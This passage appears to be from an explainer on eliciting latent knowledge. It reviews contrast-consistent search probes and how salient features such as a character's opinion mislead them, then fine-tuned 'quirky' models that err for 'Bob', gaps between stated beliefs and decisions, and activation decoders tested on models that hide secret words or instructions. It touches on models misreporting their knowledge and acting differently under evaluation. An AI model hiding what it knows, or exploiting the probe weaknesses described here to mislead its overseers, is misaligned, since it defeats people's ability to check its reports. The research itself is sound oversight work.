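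They also tried to mislead the models by putting several wrongly answered questions before each new one. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly even if it represents the right answer. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe seemed to read something more reliable than the output.

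This is less impressive because, according to a footnote in the paper, the models behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were *correct*. The unfamiliar format, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused the drop. In UnifiedQA, CCS also kept its accuracy only on activations from the encoder, which processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that lie on purpose. They add that CCS can only work if a model evaluates whether a statement is true while processing it, and that nobody knows exactly when models do this.

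### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. The case for CCS had assumed that few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The paper also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, flipping any probe's answers on any set of questions leaves the total loss unchanged, just as it was the same for the two opposite answers about cats.

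The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training may never find one that can. Still, if CCS finds the truth, it must be because truth happens to stand out in the activations, not because of the loss. The researchers therefore tested what happens when something else stands out more.

They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Without the extra word, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With it, their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by which word had been added. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did the same, some perfectly.

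No real dataset looks like that, so Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with somebody's opinion. The prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. The researchers caution that the probes may have tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than what Alice believed.

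Another experiment avoids this problem, because Alice never gives her opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a passage. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. Those probes did well on the other topics, so they had learned the task. The two simpler methods were less affected and stayed accurate on companies.

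Even without a planted distraction, the probes' accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, they did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt told "Professor Smith" to avoid common myths. Instructions to interpret questions literally, with no mention of a professor, had a similar effect. Neither change should affect a model's knowledge, but both could change the kind of writer it imitates. A probe that detects that writer's opinions would then do better. A probe that detects the truth might also do better, if the prompt leads the model to work out the answer.

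*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difficulty as one of salience. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. On ordinary questions, the probe scores well whether it has found the truth or human opinion.

### How simple is the truth?

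Burns had anticipated part of this problem. In December 2022 he guessed that the language models of the time might represent roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more, while a later, superhuman model might also represent its own view of what is true. He thought this difference could be important, and said his paper did not address it.

Burns expected a superhuman model to consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. Predicting whether people would believe an answer may help the model with an ordinary question, but predicting whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it rarely helps. Developers could list these features by searching for one, then for another uncorrelated with it, and so on. He usually imagined two to eight candidates and thought that even 1,024 would not change much.

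To pick the right one, he proposed using questions that no human can answer. A feature for human opinion should then stay near 50%, because people would be unsure, while a feature for the model's own beliefs should give a confident answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, as well as various superstitions. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent enough to satisfy a method like CCS. Some people, such as astrologers, are also confident about matters on which most people have no opinion, so confidence alone wouldn't identify the model's own beliefs.

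The SmartVault raises a further difficulty because its labeler is sure of the answer after seeing a perfect video. Both features would give confident answers, and those answers would contradict each other. Burns could reply that developers need to identify the belief feature only once, on questions that leave people unsure, and can then use it on the vault. That works if a single feature covers both kinds of question, which is plausible but would need testing.

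Christiano replied that if a model represents truth as a single direction in its activations, reporting it is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report. Training with labels and a penalty on complexity would then find the truth too. So he cared less about whether a method uses labels than about whether "report the truth" is simpler than "use what you know to give the answer that minimizes the loss".

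Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than reporting what people would say, at least for some time past human level. Burns was 75–80% confident in a related hypothesis, that superhuman models would represent the truth of a statement much as current models represent features that correlate with truth, or would need only small changes to do so. They disagreed mostly about cases far from human text. If a model understands something that people don't, Christiano saw less reason for it to represent ordinary-language claims about that subject in a very simple way. He was especially interested in programs such as those that play Go, which don't learn from a large body of mostly true sentences.

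Christiano was also less impressed by CCS's results. A model that is about to give an answer will presumably represent that answer clearly, so a probe that does about as well as the model's output might just be detecting that answer. To rule this out, researchers need models whose outputs are wrong in a known way.

### Models that err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models. They fine-tuned open language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. The mistakes followed a different rule in each of 12 datasets, for example:

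- In addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.
- Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he says yes if it is east of Greenwich.
- He takes a review to be positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

With eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this gave 96 quirky models.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). They reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior the probes recovered, much as in weak-to-strong generalization.

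The best probe, a classifier fitted to labels by logistic regression on the activations from both answers to each question, recovered 89% of the gap. Probes did best on the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes gave Bob's answer, as the output did. One explanation is that the model computes the truth first and then what this character would say, which would fit the artificial "agents" that Joshi and colleagues trained. To choose a layer without any of Bob's data, the researchers took the earliest one where a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing.

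In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's. "Difference in means" below is a simpler probe whose direction runs from the average false example to the average true one.

| Probe | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both answers | 75% |
| Difference in means on both answers | 72% |
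| Logistic regression on the question only | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The 75% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for hemispheres and review sentiment. On the two datasets about capitals and authors, the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so there was little gap to recover.

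An advantage of CCS was that it rarely switched to following the output. Because it needs no labels, adding Bob's questions to its training should have helped, but it made CCS much worse. CCS was also fragile. On Mistral 7B, for example, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format and none of it when the format varied.

The same paper tested a version of ARC's idea of detecting unusual mechanisms. A detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions flagged Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector doesn't identify the right answer, but a warning might be enough for the owner of the vault.

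These are good results for probes, and better evidence than CCS gave, because the probe was mostly right when the output was wrong. They are still only a partial test of ELK, since Bob's mistakes differ from a labeler's in ways that probably make the truth easier to find. Bob's rule is short, and fine-tuning added it after pretraining, whereas a model of what people believe is much larger, and pretraining builds it alongside everything else. The word "Bob" also marks exactly when the rule applies, while nothing in a perfect video shows that it is misleading.

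A bigger limitation is that a careful person could have found every answer. A probe that had learned to detect what a competent person would say would classify Bob's sums as false just as confidently as one that had learned to detect the truth. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the truth from well-informed human opinion, though it does distinguish the truth from the model's output.

### What a model states and what it decides

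A model's decisions can also reveal knowledge that its answers leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked the same models to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has inferred about the illness, the decision shouldn't help predict who is ill among patients with the same stated probability.

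For example, suppose a model states a 30% chance of a condition for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 turn out to have it, but only 12 of the other 60, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. Decisions carried extra information in all 16 combinations of task and model setting, though usually a modest amount. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama and by about 5–6% for the others.

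In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) set out to infer models' beliefs from their behavior. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, yes/no decisions and offers of bets. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers.

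For the most capable models, the researchers could usually predict from some of a model's answers to a case how its other answers to that case would rank against its answers to other cases. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a number inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were less coherent, and many acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. For two models, the researchers also sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case. About half of the variation in the stated probability depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed, so it isn't always clear what "the model's belief" refers to.

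Coherent answers are reassuring in medicine, but a human simulator could give them too. It would put the chance of a theft at 1 in 1,900, decline to search for the diamond and refuse a bet on a theft at 100 to 1. These answers are coherent because they all follow from the labeler's belief about the chance of a theft. The test that Yamin and colleagues used could expose a vault whose actions depend on a theft that its reports deny. But somebody would have to know which thefts had happened, and Yamin and colleagues say that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent.

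### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Researchers now also build literal reporters, called decoders, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a review is positive. The researchers add the examined model's activations to the decoder's own at the placeholder positions.

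The decoders trained on about a million examples of three tasks. They answered questions about the instructions a model had received, answered yes/no questions about a text (including whether a statement is true), and predicted up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations. For Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on one H100 chip.

The researchers then tested the decoders on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one set, each model plays a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The decoders, which had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On another task, where the model follows encoded instructions that it won't reveal, the decoders scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. Across all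 four of the paper's main tests, the best decoders did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals.

A decoder might recover the input text from the activations and answer the question from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained to read activations from Llama 3.1 averaged 64%, and so did the same model when given only the text and the question. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the text alone 68%.

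Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations. A language model that saw only the reconstruction, which could contain mistakes, did about as well as the decoder on most of the tasks. They also ran experiments in which the decoder and the model under examination had different knowledge, and the decoders often answered from their own. When a decoder had knowledge that the other model lacked, it could make up an account of that model's activations.

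A decoder that reconstructs the text and answers from it is very similar to the human simulator, except that it uses its own knowledge of the world instead of the labeler's. Because the decoder learned most of that knowledge from human text, their answers may often agree.

The secret words at least partly avoid this objection, because the decoder is a version of the original model, which never learned the secret, and the word doesn't appear in the text. A correct answer therefore probably comes from the activations, so decoders can reveal something that isn't in the input. But at 21% accuracy, they are too unreliable to tell us whether a diamond is safe.

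A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the decoder can put it into words. If a decoder reports no tampering, the activations may still encode tampering that it can't describe. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), decoders often answer even when their confidence is low. The paper describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. This should remove random errors, but it won't catch a decoder that consistently answers from its own beliefs, because its answers will agree.

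Researchers have begun to ask decoders what a model believes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use, and they present the two options in both orders in case the decoder favors the last one. Whether a decoder can answer such questions depends on its training. The decoder in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) spent 37.5% of its training on modeling users, 37.5% on predicting ordinary text, and 25% on predicting the model's responses and the next step of its reasoning. This last part rewards the decoder for predicting what the model will say, whether or not the model represents it as true.

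### Applying the transfer test

By the transfer test, the successes of these methods are weak evidence about the worst case. People can check the answers about reviews, sums and hemispheres, much of the relevant knowledge is in the pretraining text, and a linear probe can extract that knowledge. The secret words are a better test in one respect, because no pretraining text identifies the word a particular model is hiding, but the researchers chose the words and could check every answer. The failures matter more because they happened on easy cases. CCS followed Alice's opinion of film reviews that anyone could judge, and decoders answered from their own knowledge when the facts were simple, so there is little reason to expect either method to do better on a theft that nobody can detect. Probes trained with correct labels on the middle layers did not fail in this way, so they leave open Christiano's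 question of whether the truth is still simple to read when it concerns something that no person understands.
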